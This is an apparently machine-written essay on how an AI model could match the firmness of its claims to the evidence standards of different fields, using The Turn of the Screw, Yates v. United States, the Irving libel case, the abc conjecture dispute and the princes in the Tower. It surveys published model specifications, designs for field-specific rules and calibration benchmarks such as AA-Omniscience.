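| The ghosts are real | Open, with good evidence on each side |
| Miles said something in particular at school to get expelled | He admits that he "said things", but James never tells us what they were |
| Miles grows up to be Douglas, the man who owns the manuscript | Strained |
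| Mrs Grose sees Miss Jessel at the lake | Ruled out |

In the 1960s the critic Louis Rubin explored the idea that Miles, the boy in The Turn of the Screw, is Douglas. The governess is twenty when the story begins and Miles is about ten, and Douglas says that she was ten years older than he was. Like Miles, Douglas had a younger sister in her care. Rubin uses these details cleverly, but Miles dies in the last sentence, so a critic who accepts the idea must suppose that the governess made up his death, which nothing else in the story requires. A critic can find evidence for a reading that still isn't a good one.

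Appealing to James's intentions doesn't settle whether the ghosts are real. In his 1908 preface he calls Quint and Miss Jessel goblins and demons, which suggests that they are. He also writes that he kept the governess's record of events clear, but her explanation of them is "a different matter". If he meant to leave readers in doubt, even on Hirsch's theory the correct reading is that the story is ambiguous. An assistant should therefore give both main readings and mention Rubin's only if someone asks.

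### When the answer depends on the place

In 2007 an officer found undersized grouper on John Yates's fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico. Yates had the fish thrown overboard, and a jury convicted him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. Congress had passed the law after the Enron accounting scandal. Judges who stress the ordinary meaning of words are likely to say that a fish is a tangible object, while those who stress a law's purpose may say that Congress was thinking of things like hard drives.

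The US Supreme Court ruled for Yates by five votes to four in 2015. Four of the justices in the majority used the surrounding words and the law's purpose to interpret "tangible object" as an object that records or preserves information. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the dissenters, objected that a fish is plainly a tangible object. The argument over methods continues, but the question about fish now has one legal answer, and an assistant should give it even if it finds the dissent more persuasive.

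Appeals courts can also give opposite answers at the same time. A federal law makes it a crime to exceed one's authorised access to a computer. Suppose the employee in Texas had opened customer files she was allowed to see, but did so to commit fraud. In 2010 the appeals court that covers Texas held that this could break the law. In 2012 the court that covers California held that misusing files a person is entitled to open does not break it. For nine years the correct answer depended on where she worked, until the Supreme Court adopted the narrower reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

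While such a split lasts, an assistant that knows where the user lives should give her the answer for that place. It should mention the conflict only if it could affect her, for example because the Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case. If it doesn't know where she lives, it should ask or list the answers by place. Telling her only that "courts disagree, so this may be illegal" would be accurate but almost useless.

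### Dispute and denial

In 1993 the American historian Deborah Lipstadt described the British writer David Irving as a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence. He sued her and her publisher, Penguin, for libel in London, where the law required them to prove that her statements were substantially true. The historian Richard Evans and two researchers spent about two years tracing Irving's claims to their sources.

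One source was the telephone log of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. In an entry for 30 November 1941, Himmler noted that a transport of Jews from Berlin was not to be liquidated. Irving had presented this as proof that Hitler forbade the killing of Jews in general, but the entry concerns one trainload and doesn't mention Hitler. In another entry, Irving misread "haben" ("have") as "Juden" ("Jews"), which turned an instruction about SS administrators into an order that Jews should stay where they were.

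Mr Justice Gray, who decided the case in April 2000, noted that Irving's errors all tended to exonerate Hitler. If ten honest mistakes, such as misread handwriting, were each as likely to harm Hitler's reputation as to help it, the chance that all ten would help is 1 in 1,024. Gray found that Irving had "persistently and deliberately misrepresented and manipulated historical evidence". He also stressed that it wasn't his job to decide what had happened under the Nazis. His ruling is evidence about how Irving treated documents, and the Holocaust itself is established by documents, testimony and physical remains.

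Historians of the Holocaust disagree about a great deal. Christopher Browning argues that Hitler had approved the murder of all Europe's Jews by October 1941, while Christian Gerlach argues that he announced the decision that December. Both know the same documents and quote them accurately, and neither doubts that the murders took place. An assistant should give both dates when asked when Hitler decided, but one answer when asked whether the Holocaust happened, even if the person asks for "both sides".

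### A contested proof

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, yet mathematicians have argued for 14 years about one by Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University. It is a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed independently in 1985, according to Scientific American's *Proof Claimed for Deep Connection between Prime Numbers*. A valid proof would settle many famous problems about equations in whole numbers.

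Take positive whole numbers with no common factor, where a + b = c. Multiply together the different primes that divide a, b or c, using each prime once, and call the result d. Usually d is bigger than c. For 4 + 9 = 13, d is 2 × 3 × 13 = 78. But for 3 + 125 = 128, d is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The conjecture, as O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, states it, is that for every ε > 0 only finitely many such sums have:

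c > d^(1 + ε)

With ε = 0.4, for example, 3 + 125 = 128 is an exception because 30^1.4 is about 117. But the full list of exceptions should be finite.

Mochizuki announced his proof in August 2012. Three months later, O'Neil objected that a proof has to convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki, and reported that a crucial step, Corollary 3.12, didn't follow. A journal based at Mochizuki's institute still published the proof in 2021. Joshi (2025) argues in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* that the proof is incomplete, but that Scholze and Stix were wrong to claim that the structures it needs can't exist.

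Lean has not settled the argument. When ZEN Mathematics Center (2026) announced the LANA project in March, the project had already spent more than a year trying to understand and verify the theory. In July it reported a step that it could not prove. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concludes that this is exactly where Scholze and Stix found the problem, and that the journal's referees failed. A commenter on the same post quotes LANA's report, which says that the flaw Scholze and Stix described doesn't by itself defeat Mochizuki's strategy, and that the unproved step is "not manifestly false". LANA suspends judgement in ZEN Mathematics Center's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026).

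Mochizuki maintains that his critics have misread him. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he calls the theory's logic "rather simple" and hopes to use Lean to communicate it, but he describes his own code as still "skeletal". The nLab wiki page *Mochizuki's corollary 3.12* says that Scholze and Stix showed his proof of the corollary to be incorrect. That is a little too strong if it means that the proof can't be repaired. But an argument with an unproved step isn't yet a proof, so "mathematicians disagree about whether abc has been proved" would be too kind to Mochizuki.

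The conjecture may soon be settled by another route. On 8 December 2026 Spider's Web's *A mathematician from Anthropic has announced that he solved several of the greatest puzzles. With Claude's help* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, who released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, had announced a solution to abc. He has published the statements of his theorems and promised the proofs later. His record makes this much better evidence than an ordinary announcement, but nobody can check a proof that isn't out. On that date, a good answer would be:

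> There is no published proof that mathematicians generally accept. Mochizuki's 2012 proof has a step that others haven't been able to verify. Levent Alpöge has just announced a separate solution, using Claude, but hasn't released the proof. This could change within days, so it's worth checking for news.

An open question can be settled overnight. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939, on a Sunday afternoon in July, and how others had verified it by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. An assistant relying on its training could have gone on calling the question open for months.

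### Presenting a range of answers

Taylor Sorensen, Jared Moore and colleagues proposed in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that a model could answer some questions by giving every reasonable answer. They call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

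An answer can meet one of those conditions without meeting the other. Many people may believe something that the evidence refutes, and few people have any opinion on when Hitler decided on the Holocaust. Popularity may be a sensible criterion for questions about values, where Sorensen and colleagues' proposal is most attractive, but for a question within an academic field, an assistant should rely on the evidence.

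The opposite danger is that a model picks one meaning of a term and hides the others. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines ambiguity collapse as a model settling on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out its meaning. People do this too, but the paper argues that models do it on a much larger scale, in confident prose that users treat as final, and without the appeal procedures that a court offers.

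In one of their examples, a Khan Academy chatbot told a student that the green light at the end of Daisy's dock in *The Great Gatsby* "represents my yearning for the past" and a hope of reuniting with Daisy. The chatbot was apparently speaking as Gatsby, who might well see only one meaning in the light, so this isn't the clearest case. A student would lose more if a neutral tutor said the same thing. Collapsing several meanings into one can also become permanent. If a model translates *The Turn of the Screw* and renders "dispossessed" with a word that can only mean "freed from a demon", readers can't tell from the translation that the English allowed other meanings.

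Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful, and they don't measure how often doing so causes harm. For borderline cases, they suggest a short explanation of the reasons on each side. This helps when, for example, a model is asked whether a fish is a tangible object. It would naturally say yes, which is right in ordinary English but wrong under the statute.

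False balance is the mistake of presenting a lopsided dispute as an even one. Climate scientists were nowhere near evenly divided over whether humans contribute to global warming. Yet Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that about 53% of the articles they sampled from leading American newspapers, published from 1988 to 2002, gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute and the view that the warming is entirely natural.

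Stating how many experts hold each view may not be enough to correct the impression that they are more divided than they are. In experiments that the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 2016, people saw how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with a statement. Those who also read a comment from an economist on each side distinguished less sharply between questions on which the experts largely agreed and questions on which they were split. An assistant that writes "97% of specialists disagree, but some argue that…" and then gives each side a paragraph may have the same effect. It should give a marginal view a clause, or leave it out unless the user asks.

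### A test for live disagreement

A live disagreement is one in which informed people who know the evidence still hold different views. An assistant can test for one by asking four questions:

1. Can it name someone with relevant expertise who holds each view now, and has seen the latest evidence?
2. Does each side report its sources accurately?
3. Does each side have an answer to the best evidence against it that outsiders to its own circle can check?
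4. Are both sides answering the same question?

Browning and Gerlach pass. So do the main readings of the ghosts, provided both critics are asking about the story, rather than one of them asking about James. Irving fails on accuracy. Some of Mochizuki's colleagues accept his proof, but for now it fails the third question because people who spent over a year on the theory still can't verify the step. When a view fails, the assistant should give one answer and mention the failed view only if the user is likely to come across it.

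Counting how many experts disagree works badly when nearly a whole field is mistaken. In the early 20th century, most white American historians described Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War, as a disaster caused by giving Black men the vote. W. E. B. Du Bois argued against them in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), and the profession's leading journal didn't review the book. An assistant that counted historians in 1935 would have found almost no disagreement. An assistant that asked whether Du Bois had answered the evidence against him might have done better, because historians have largely come to agree with him since the 1960s.

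Mathematicians can be misled together too. In October 2026 an OpenAI paper solved what had been the best-known open problem in operator algebras, a branch of analysis. *Kawahigashi Seminar News* (2026) reports that a specialist who judged the paper correct said the field had been facing the wrong way for 30 years. Polling specialists beforehand would have revealed only what they expected.

An assistant can't assume from such examples that every dissenter is right, because most people who think a whole field is wrong are mistaken. It can attribute the majority view to the field, and take a dissenter seriously if she quotes her sources accurately and explains evidence that the majority view can't.

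Political division causes a different problem, because people may hold a view for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In 1940 the Soviet secret police murdered about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them at Katyn. For decades historians in the Soviet Union blamed the Germans, while most Western historians blamed the Soviets. A simple count of experts would have shown a disagreement until the Soviet government admitted responsibility in 1990. But a Soviet historian who blamed his own government could have lost his job or worse, so his agreement with his colleagues was very weak evidence of who had killed the prisoners.

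## How a rule that varies by field could be written

A developer who wants an assistant to treat proofs, chronicles, statutes and novels differently has to put that in writing for the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish model specifications and want their models to be honest about uncertainty, but neither company organises its rules on evidence by academic discipline.

### What the current specifications ask for

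*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) compares guiding Anthropic's models with clear rules to relying on their judgment. Clear rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, and make violations easier to spot. But nobody can write a rule for every situation, and a rule can do harm if a model follows it where it doesn't serve its purpose. Askell and colleagues therefore "generally favor cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules", and try to explain the rules they do set.

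Claude's constitution asks Claude to be calibrated, to admit what it doesn't know, and to present several perspectives where there is no consensus. Its honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so Claude can write a persuasive essay at a user's request without lying. The constitution comes closest to a field-specific standard in discussing professional roles. When Claude helps a journalist, for example, it should source and check facts as an exemplary journalist would. That advice would also suit a historian or a lawyer, but a role doesn't determine what evidence a claim needs. A journalist might reasonably report a new theorem because two independent experts vouch for it, but the theorem still needs a proof.

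Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to respect standards that users expect but don't mention. Someone who wants a bug fixed probably doesn't want the program rewritten in another language, but wouldn't think to say so. Similarly, a historian who wants help with an article probably expects footnotes that name the archive. Claude could therefore follow many of a field's conventions without a separate rule for each.

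OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) is more detailed. It tells models to express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does. They should be more explicit when they are less sure and when a wrong answer could do more harm, which is close to the earlier argument about stakes. They should also leave out uncertain details that the answer doesn't need, such as a half-remembered page number.

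OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order doesn't determine when a model should guess, because a guess could be right or wrong. Suppose a hedged right answer earns 0.8 points and no answer earns 0. If a hedged wrong answer loses 0.1 points, a hedged guess scores better on average than no answer when its chance of being right is above about 11%. That threshold rises to about 56% if a hedged wrong answer loses 1 point. Both sets of numbers fit OpenAI's ranking, so a developer still has to decide how bad each mistake is.

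OpenAI divides contested questions into matters of fact, personal preference and morality. On facts, a model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, it should present relevant context and perspectives without taking a side, though it should say plainly that slavery is wrong. It should give each view attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". The most accepted view is usually also the best supported, but this was not true among American historians of Reconstruction in 1935.

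Literary interpretation doesn't fit any of these categories well. The closest instruction is that a model asked for an opinion should present it as subjective instead of expressing uncertainty. This is partly right for "The Turn of the Screw", since assigning probabilities to readings of it makes little sense. But if the assistant only called every reading subjective, the student couldn't tell that Edmund Wilson's reading has much better support than the idea that Miles grows up to be Douglas. A clause about literary studies would help.

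Some of OpenAI's examples already serve partly as field rules. In one, a user asks why one company wants to acquire another. The model breaks the rule if it states a motive as fact or dismisses the question as speculation. In the approved answer, the model gives the reported reasons, suggests another possible one, and points out that neither company has confirmed anything. An assistant could handle a question about Richard III's motives in almost the same way. In another example, the model gets a hard problem from a mathematics competition. OpenAI treats an honest account of failed attempts as a minor fault, but a confident wrong solution as a violation.

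OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains which of these defaults can change with context. A user's tone or subject can shift the style of an answer without an explicit request. Truthfulness and objectivity change only if someone explicitly asks, because they shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". This roughly matches the earlier split between what the evidence supports and how a field words it. Context can also change the default of expressing uncertainty, so an assistant might drop some hedges in casual conversation. But OpenAI's rule against lying also covers withholding information that would materially change what the user believes, so hedges that would do this should stay.

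OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two updates to the specification since October 2025. The December update mainly concerned teenagers. In August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The clarification would help with a question such as "why did Richard confess to killing the princes?", since he never confessed. As OpenAI describes them, neither August change is about particular disciplines.

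OpenAI has written at least one rule with particular professions in mind. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "Provide information without giving regulated advice" among the rules in the February 2025 Model Spec. The rule applied to areas such as law and medicine, but it addressed the risks of giving professional advice, not what counts as evidence in either field.

### Four designs for one question

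Suppose a user asks "Did Richard III have the princes in the Tower killed?" and gives no context. A developer could prepare an assistant for this question in at least four ways:

| Design | An instruction the assistant might have | What it would probably answer |
|---|---|---|
| One general principle | State each claim as firmly as the evidence supports | Probably, though nobody has proved it |
| A table of rules by field | In history, name the main sources, their dates and their authors' interests | Probably, with a comparison of Mancini and More |
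| Settings | Short answers, two sources, uncertainty as a percentage | About 75%, with two sources |
| Norms for weighing sources | Judge witnesses by their access and interests, and count copies once | An estimate based on how many independent accounts blame Richard |

A general principle covers fields that nobody thought to list, such as musicology and archaeology. It also avoids a side effect of narrow rules. Askell and colleagues worry that if they trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the user, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping. Similarly, a rule that the assistant must always say "critics disagree" about literature could teach it to avoid taking positions in general.

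The principle's weakness is that it leaves a lot to the model's existing habits. Liu and Cohan found that a model's hedges can reflect quite different levels of confidence on different sets of questions. An instruction to be as firm as the evidence supports could therefore produce one standard in law and another in history, though nobody chose either. If the assistant told one user that Richard "probably" killed the princes and another that he "may have", neither user could tell whether it had broken the rule.

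A table of rules is easier to check, because a tester can see whether an answer about the princes gives the date of More's account and mentions his loyalties. OpenAI similarly argues for explicit policies because a model has only the current conversation to go on, which rarely covers the user's full situation. Even if the model could derive the right behaviour with enough reasoning, a written policy makes its answers more consistent.

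But somebody has to write the table and keep it up to date. Universities have hundreds of specialities, and the kinds of argument Toulmin described don't match their departments. A rule that records a field's current habits can also go out of date quickly, as the fall in historians' hedging since 1960 suggests.

The assistant will sometimes choose the wrong row as well. If each row had its own threshold for asserting a claim, the assistant would sometimes state weak claims as fact because of this error. The error would matter much less if the rows covered only citation style and vocabulary. It is therefore safer to put the most important requirements in rules that apply to every row.

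*Epistemic Alignment* (2025) argues for settings that let users specify how a chatbot answers. Users already ask chatbots to cite reputable sources or express appropriate uncertainty, but the usual interfaces give them no structured way to set such preferences, so they copy prompts from one another in online communities, often without evidence that the prompts work. The paper also criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for giving users no way to verify that a model has followed their preferences.

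Settings are useful because the user often knows things that the assistant doesn't, such as whether she is preparing a seminar paper or a pub quiz, and whether she finds percentages helpful. OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, so showing percentages would be a natural setting. But a beginner may not know what to ask for. A student who wants to know if her lemma holds might choose "explain with examples" when she needs a proof. Someone who finds hedges annoying might switch them off and then mistake the unhedged answers for certain ones.

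The company that deploys the assistant can choose settings too, and its users may never see them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this. A publisher of books defending Richard could set up a similar assistant, and a student might take its case for his innocence as a neutral assessment. OpenAI forbids this kind of hidden bias where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT. Settings are best used for length, format and citation style. If a company wants the assistant to take a side, the user should be able to see that.

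*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) argues that developers should publish the norms by which their models form and express beliefs, so that other people can challenge them. Its main example is a bias in which models rated an argument lower when told it came from someone whose expected politics didn't fit it. An assistant with the same bias might mark down a good argument for Richard's guilt because it came from a member of a society devoted to clearing his name. That would be a mistake, because the assistant can assess the argument directly.

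Explicit norms of this kind deal with the evidence itself, so they still work when the assistant can't tell what field it is in. Their weakness is that a norm such as "weigh the source" needs different content in each field. In another of OpenAI's examples, two students, Mike and Maria, submit the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem, and the model must give them the same score. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, but in law it matters which court made a ruling, and in history it matters who the witness was.

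A developer can combine the four designs, and Askell and colleagues suggest a sensible way to decide where to use each. They think firm rules make most sense when mistakes are severe, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when people could profit from manipulating the model. The first two reasons justify a firm rule against inventing citations. Weighing Mancini's account against More's needs judgement, guided by norms for weighing sources, because no rule could settle in advance how much each should count. The developer can make footnote style a setting.

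### Recognising the field

An assistant can work out the field from the subject of the question, the user's purpose and the document they are writing, but these clues often conflict. Suppose a novelist asks whether a noncompete clause would bind a character who lives in Houston. The subject is law, but she is writing fiction to entertain readers.

Most of the conflict disappears if each clue governs a different part of the evidence standard. The subject of the claim determines the kind of support it needs, so the assistant should use the Texas statute and rulings, as it would for the employee. The novelist's purpose affects how much checking is worthwhile, and she loses little if a recent ruling has changed a detail. The document affects how the assistant presents the answer, so a character can say "they'll sue you, and they'll probably win" without citing a case.

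The assistant should identify each claim's field, because a single answer often covers several. An essay on "The Turn of the Screw" might interpret a scene, give the date of a revised edition and quote a letter. The interpretation needs support from a literary argument, the date from a bibliography, and the quotation from an archive or a reliable printed edition.

An assistant that sorted questions into fields by keyword would make many mistakes that a human reader would avoid. "Prove" means one thing in a question about a lemma and another in a question about Richard III's guilt, and "Richard III" may refer to the king or the play. The assistant should instead ask what would show the claim to be false. A counterexample would refute the lemma, and a line from Shakespeare's play would refute a claim about its plot.

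Sometimes the conversation doesn't contain enough information. OpenAI tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. For example, if a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume she means Rochester, New York, and mention that there are others. For the princes, the assistant can likewise answer about the real king and add a sentence about the play, which takes the user a few seconds to read. But it should ask the employee which state she works in if she hasn't said, because the answer depends on it.

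Users may also claim expertise that an assistant can't verify. If someone says she is a law professor, the assistant can reasonably use legal terms without explaining them, since the worst likely result is that she has to ask what one means. But her job shouldn't make the assistant any more confident that a particular ruling is still in force. If she offers a good argument about the ruling, that argument deserves weight.

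### The princes in three settings

A student in a history seminar who asks who killed the princes wants to know what happened in 1483. A suitable answer would be:

> Nobody knows for certain, but I think Richard III probably had them killed. He controlled the Tower, he had a motive, and he never showed the boys in public when rumours of their deaths were helping his enemies. The evidence is circumstantial, though. Mancini, the best early source, couldn't find out what had happened. More describes the murder in detail, but he wrote about thirty years later and under the Tudors.

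In a class on Shakespeare's "Richard III", the same words are most likely a question about the plot, and the plot is not in doubt:

> In the play, Richard has the princes killed. He tells Buckingham, "I wish the bastards dead", and when Buckingham hesitates, he turns to Tyrrel, who has two men smother the boys. The story goes back to Thomas More, so the play isn't separate evidence about the real Richard.

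The first three sentences need no hedge, and the student can support them from the text. The last sentence is included because people easily mistake the play's version for history. Shakespeare worked from chronicles that had incorporated More's account.

A student who is prosecuting Richard in a mock trial wants a speech that argues for one side:

> Members of the jury, Richard took the boy's crown and held him in his Tower. When rumours spread that both princes were dead, he could have silenced them in an afternoon by showing the boys to the people of London. He never did, because he had already had them killed.

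The last sentence is much firmer than anything in the seminar answer, but the assistant isn't asserting it itself. The jury knows that a prosecutor will argue for guilt and that the defence will reply. The assistant should tell the student, outside the speech, that this is the prosecution's case and that the evidence may well not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. It should also warn her that Tyrell's reported confession would probably be hearsay.

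OpenAI generally wants its models to fulfil requests to argue for a position. In its example, an argument that Stalin was a good leader opens by acknowledging that he was responsible for millions of deaths. A prosecutor can't open her speech with the case for the defence, so here the qualification belongs in the note to the student. Putting it there also keeps it visible to the person who might otherwise reuse the speech as history.

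Even in the speech, the assistant can't invent evidence, such as a signed order from Richard, or change a quotation from Mancini to make it stronger. Many mock trial competitions give both teams a fixed set of documents and forbid them to add important facts, so the assistant should ask for those documents before it writes. If More's account isn't among them, the prosecutor may not be able to use it.

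The assistant's estimate of whether the real Richard ordered the killings must stay the same in all three settings. Suppose it puts the chance at 75% in the seminar, then learns that the next user is playing the prosecutor. A teacher would have been just as likely to assign her that role if Richard had been innocent, so the assignment isn't evidence either way and the chance is still 75%. If the prosecutor stops to ask whether he really did it, she should get the same estimate as the student in the seminar.

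### Mixed subjects

Legal history falls under two of our fields, law and history. In 1484 Parliament declared Edward IV's sons illegitimate, on the grounds that he had agreed to marry another woman before he married their mother. Suppose a student asks whether the boys were illegitimate. If the assistant treats this as a legal question, it may quote the act and say yes. If it treats it as a historical question, it may say that the act proves nothing, because Richard III needed it to justify taking the throne.

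Dividing the question into claims works better. The assistant can state flatly what the act declared, because that is a matter of legal text. Church courts normally dealt with the validity of marriages, so whether Parliament could decide such a matter is a question about 15th-century law. Whether Edward had made the earlier agreement is a question of evidence, much of which comes from people who supported Richard's claim.

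The final answer can't be more certain than the claims it depends on. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that Edward made the agreement, and a 90% chance that, if he did, it made his later marriage invalid. The chance that both are true is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. An assistant that assumed he made the agreement could get the law right and still be badly wrong.

Fermat's Last Theorem needs the same treatment. Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that he had found a wonderful proof. The theorem is certainly true, because Andrew Wiles eventually proved it, but that doesn't settle the historical question of whether Fermat had a valid proof. Most mathematicians doubt that he did, partly because Wiles needed methods that nobody had in the 17th century.

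### When a user says it is "just interpretation"

Suppose a student writes in a history essay that Thomas More saw the princes murdered. The assistant points out that More was about five at the time and that nothing suggests he was there. She replies that history is all interpretation, and that this is her interpretation. If the assistant accepts this and helps her defend the sentence, it has let her lower the standard of evidence by calling a factual claim an interpretation.

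Where More was in 1483 doesn't depend on how anyone describes the question. OpenAI's rule that the facts in an answer to an objective question "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased" is suitable here. The assistant can ask what would refute the claim. If a date or a document could, the claim is factual. The assistant might then suggest an actual interpretation that the student could support from More's text, such as that More wrote about the murder as vividly as if he had seen it.

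Relabelling also works in the other direction, since a critic may insist that the governess's madness is a fact, or a lawyer may present her forecast of a ruling as settled law. The assistant should correct both in the same way, by explaining what kind of support the claim has. It can help the critic argue forcefully for madness without agreeing that every other reading is false.

Users who say that a question is a matter of interpretation are sometimes at least partly right. "Richard III was a tyrant" combines facts with a judgement. It is well established that he had Lord Hastings executed without a trial in June 1483. Whether that and his other actions make him a tyrant depends on what the word means and on whether we judge him by the standards of his time. The assistant should hold a student to the evidence about Hastings but leave her free to argue about whether "tyrant" is the right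 word.

An explicit request for advocacy is different from relabelling. If the student asks for the best case that Richard was innocent, both she and the assistant know that the result will be one-sided, which is why OpenAI wants changes of factual stance to be explicit. If she later asks the assistant to turn the speech into a paragraph for her history essay, "He had already had them killed" would become an unsupported assertion, although it was acceptable from a prosecutor. The assistant should put the qualification back and tell her why.

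Relabelling fits Anthropic's criteria for firm rules well, because a user can gain from it and easily try again with a new label. If the assistant judged each label afresh, a persistent user would probably find one that worked. A firm rule that labels don't change how likely a claim is to be true removes most of the incentive to relabel, and it places little burden on honest users because they can still ask for fiction or advocacy.

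### A specimen rule

The following rule of about 150 words is an illustration, not an excerpt from any developer's specification. Its core contains the most important requirements, so they still apply if the assistant misidentifies the field. The clauses for the four fields cover only what support to look for and which mistake to avoid. A developer would still need worked examples for the hard cases, and settings for length and citation style.

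The rule could begin with standards for every field. The assistant should state a claim only as firmly as its support allows, never invent evidence, and check more when mistakes would do more harm. A user's role or label for a claim doesn't change how likely it is. The assistant may invent things in requested fiction and take a side in requested advocacy, but its own comments should meet these standards. In mathematics, it should call a statement proved only if a complete proof exists, and name any gap. In history, it should weigh sources by date, access, interest and independence, and label reconstructions. In law, it should name the jurisdiction, confirm that authorities are still in force or say it hasn't, and separate rules from forecasts. In literary studies, it should quote only from a text it can see, state the plot as fact, and argue for readings. When the field is mixed or unclear,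 it should split the question into claims and give each the support its subject needs. If the field is still unclear, it should state its assumption and apply the general standards, but ask first if a wrong assumption could do serious harm.

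## How to test whether an assistant gets each field right

A developer who writes a rule for each field also needs to know whether the assistant follows it, and an overall score can hide a failure in one field. In the earlier calibration example, the assistant gave 100 answers at 80% confidence and got 80 right. But 50 of those answers were in history, and it got only 32 of them right, where a well-calibrated assistant would get about 40.

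A well-calibrated assistant would do this badly by chance on only about one set of 50 questions in 160. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a count like this, is √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.8 answers, so the history result is about 2.8 standard errors too low.

Smaller gaps take many more questions to detect. If the assistant's true accuracy in history were 75%, a 50-question test would usually miss the problem, because the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points. With 256 questions, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, so a 5-point gap is two standard errors, but the test would still miss it about half the time.

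Testing more fields produces more false alarms. If a developer tests 20 fields and investigates every score that is more than two standard errors from its expected value, she should expect about one false alarm even when the assistant is well calibrated in all of them.

### Short factual questions

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark of recall and hallucination mentioned earlier, reports results for six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched it in late 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. An AI agent using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. Each question has one short answer, such as a name or a date. One question asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas case, *Loveless v. Diehl*. The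 models can't search for the answer, and they are told that it is better to admit not knowing than to be wrong.

Another model sorts the answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstentions (a). The main score is the Omniscience Index:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

It runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so by the threshold formula given earlier, a model does best if it answers whenever it is more than 50% sure. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

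hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one. At launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each got 39% of the questions right, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. They therefore got about 49% and 39% of all the questions wrong, which gives an index of roughly −10 for GPT-5 and 0 for Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36% right but had the best index, 4.8, because it guessed less. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

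No model was best in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

These results help a law firm choose between models by showing which did best in law. They are less useful for finding out whether one model is less reliable in law than in mathematics, because the domain chart scales scores within each domain, so scores from different domains can't be compared. Law is also the only one of our four fields with its own domain. The firm that made the test has released 10% of the original questions so that others can run it, but warns that this sample is too small to give reliable results for a single domain.

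Models have improved greatly since the launch. GPT-6 Astra later reached an index of 44 on the original questions, according to Artificial Analysis. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and most models score lower on it because the questions have changed. Before Claude Fable 5.2 came out, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

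The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong. Fable 5.1 scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, and otherwise Carbon does. At the penalty of 50 that we assumed for the employee, saying nothing would score higher than either model, which is a good reason to give the assistant a search tool.

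Short factual questions can't show whether an assistant understands what counts as support for a claim. It could know who proved a theorem but be unable to spot a gap in the proof. It could name the county in *Loveless v. Diehl* without knowing whether later courts still follow the case, or give the year of Henry James's revision but be unable to argue for a reading of the story. The benchmark also excludes questions with more than one sound answer.

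Its grading also gives no credit for a useful hedge. In one grading example, a model is asked who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the answer counts as an abstention and scores the same as silence, even though it would leave a user only two names to look up.

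### Citations that sway a model

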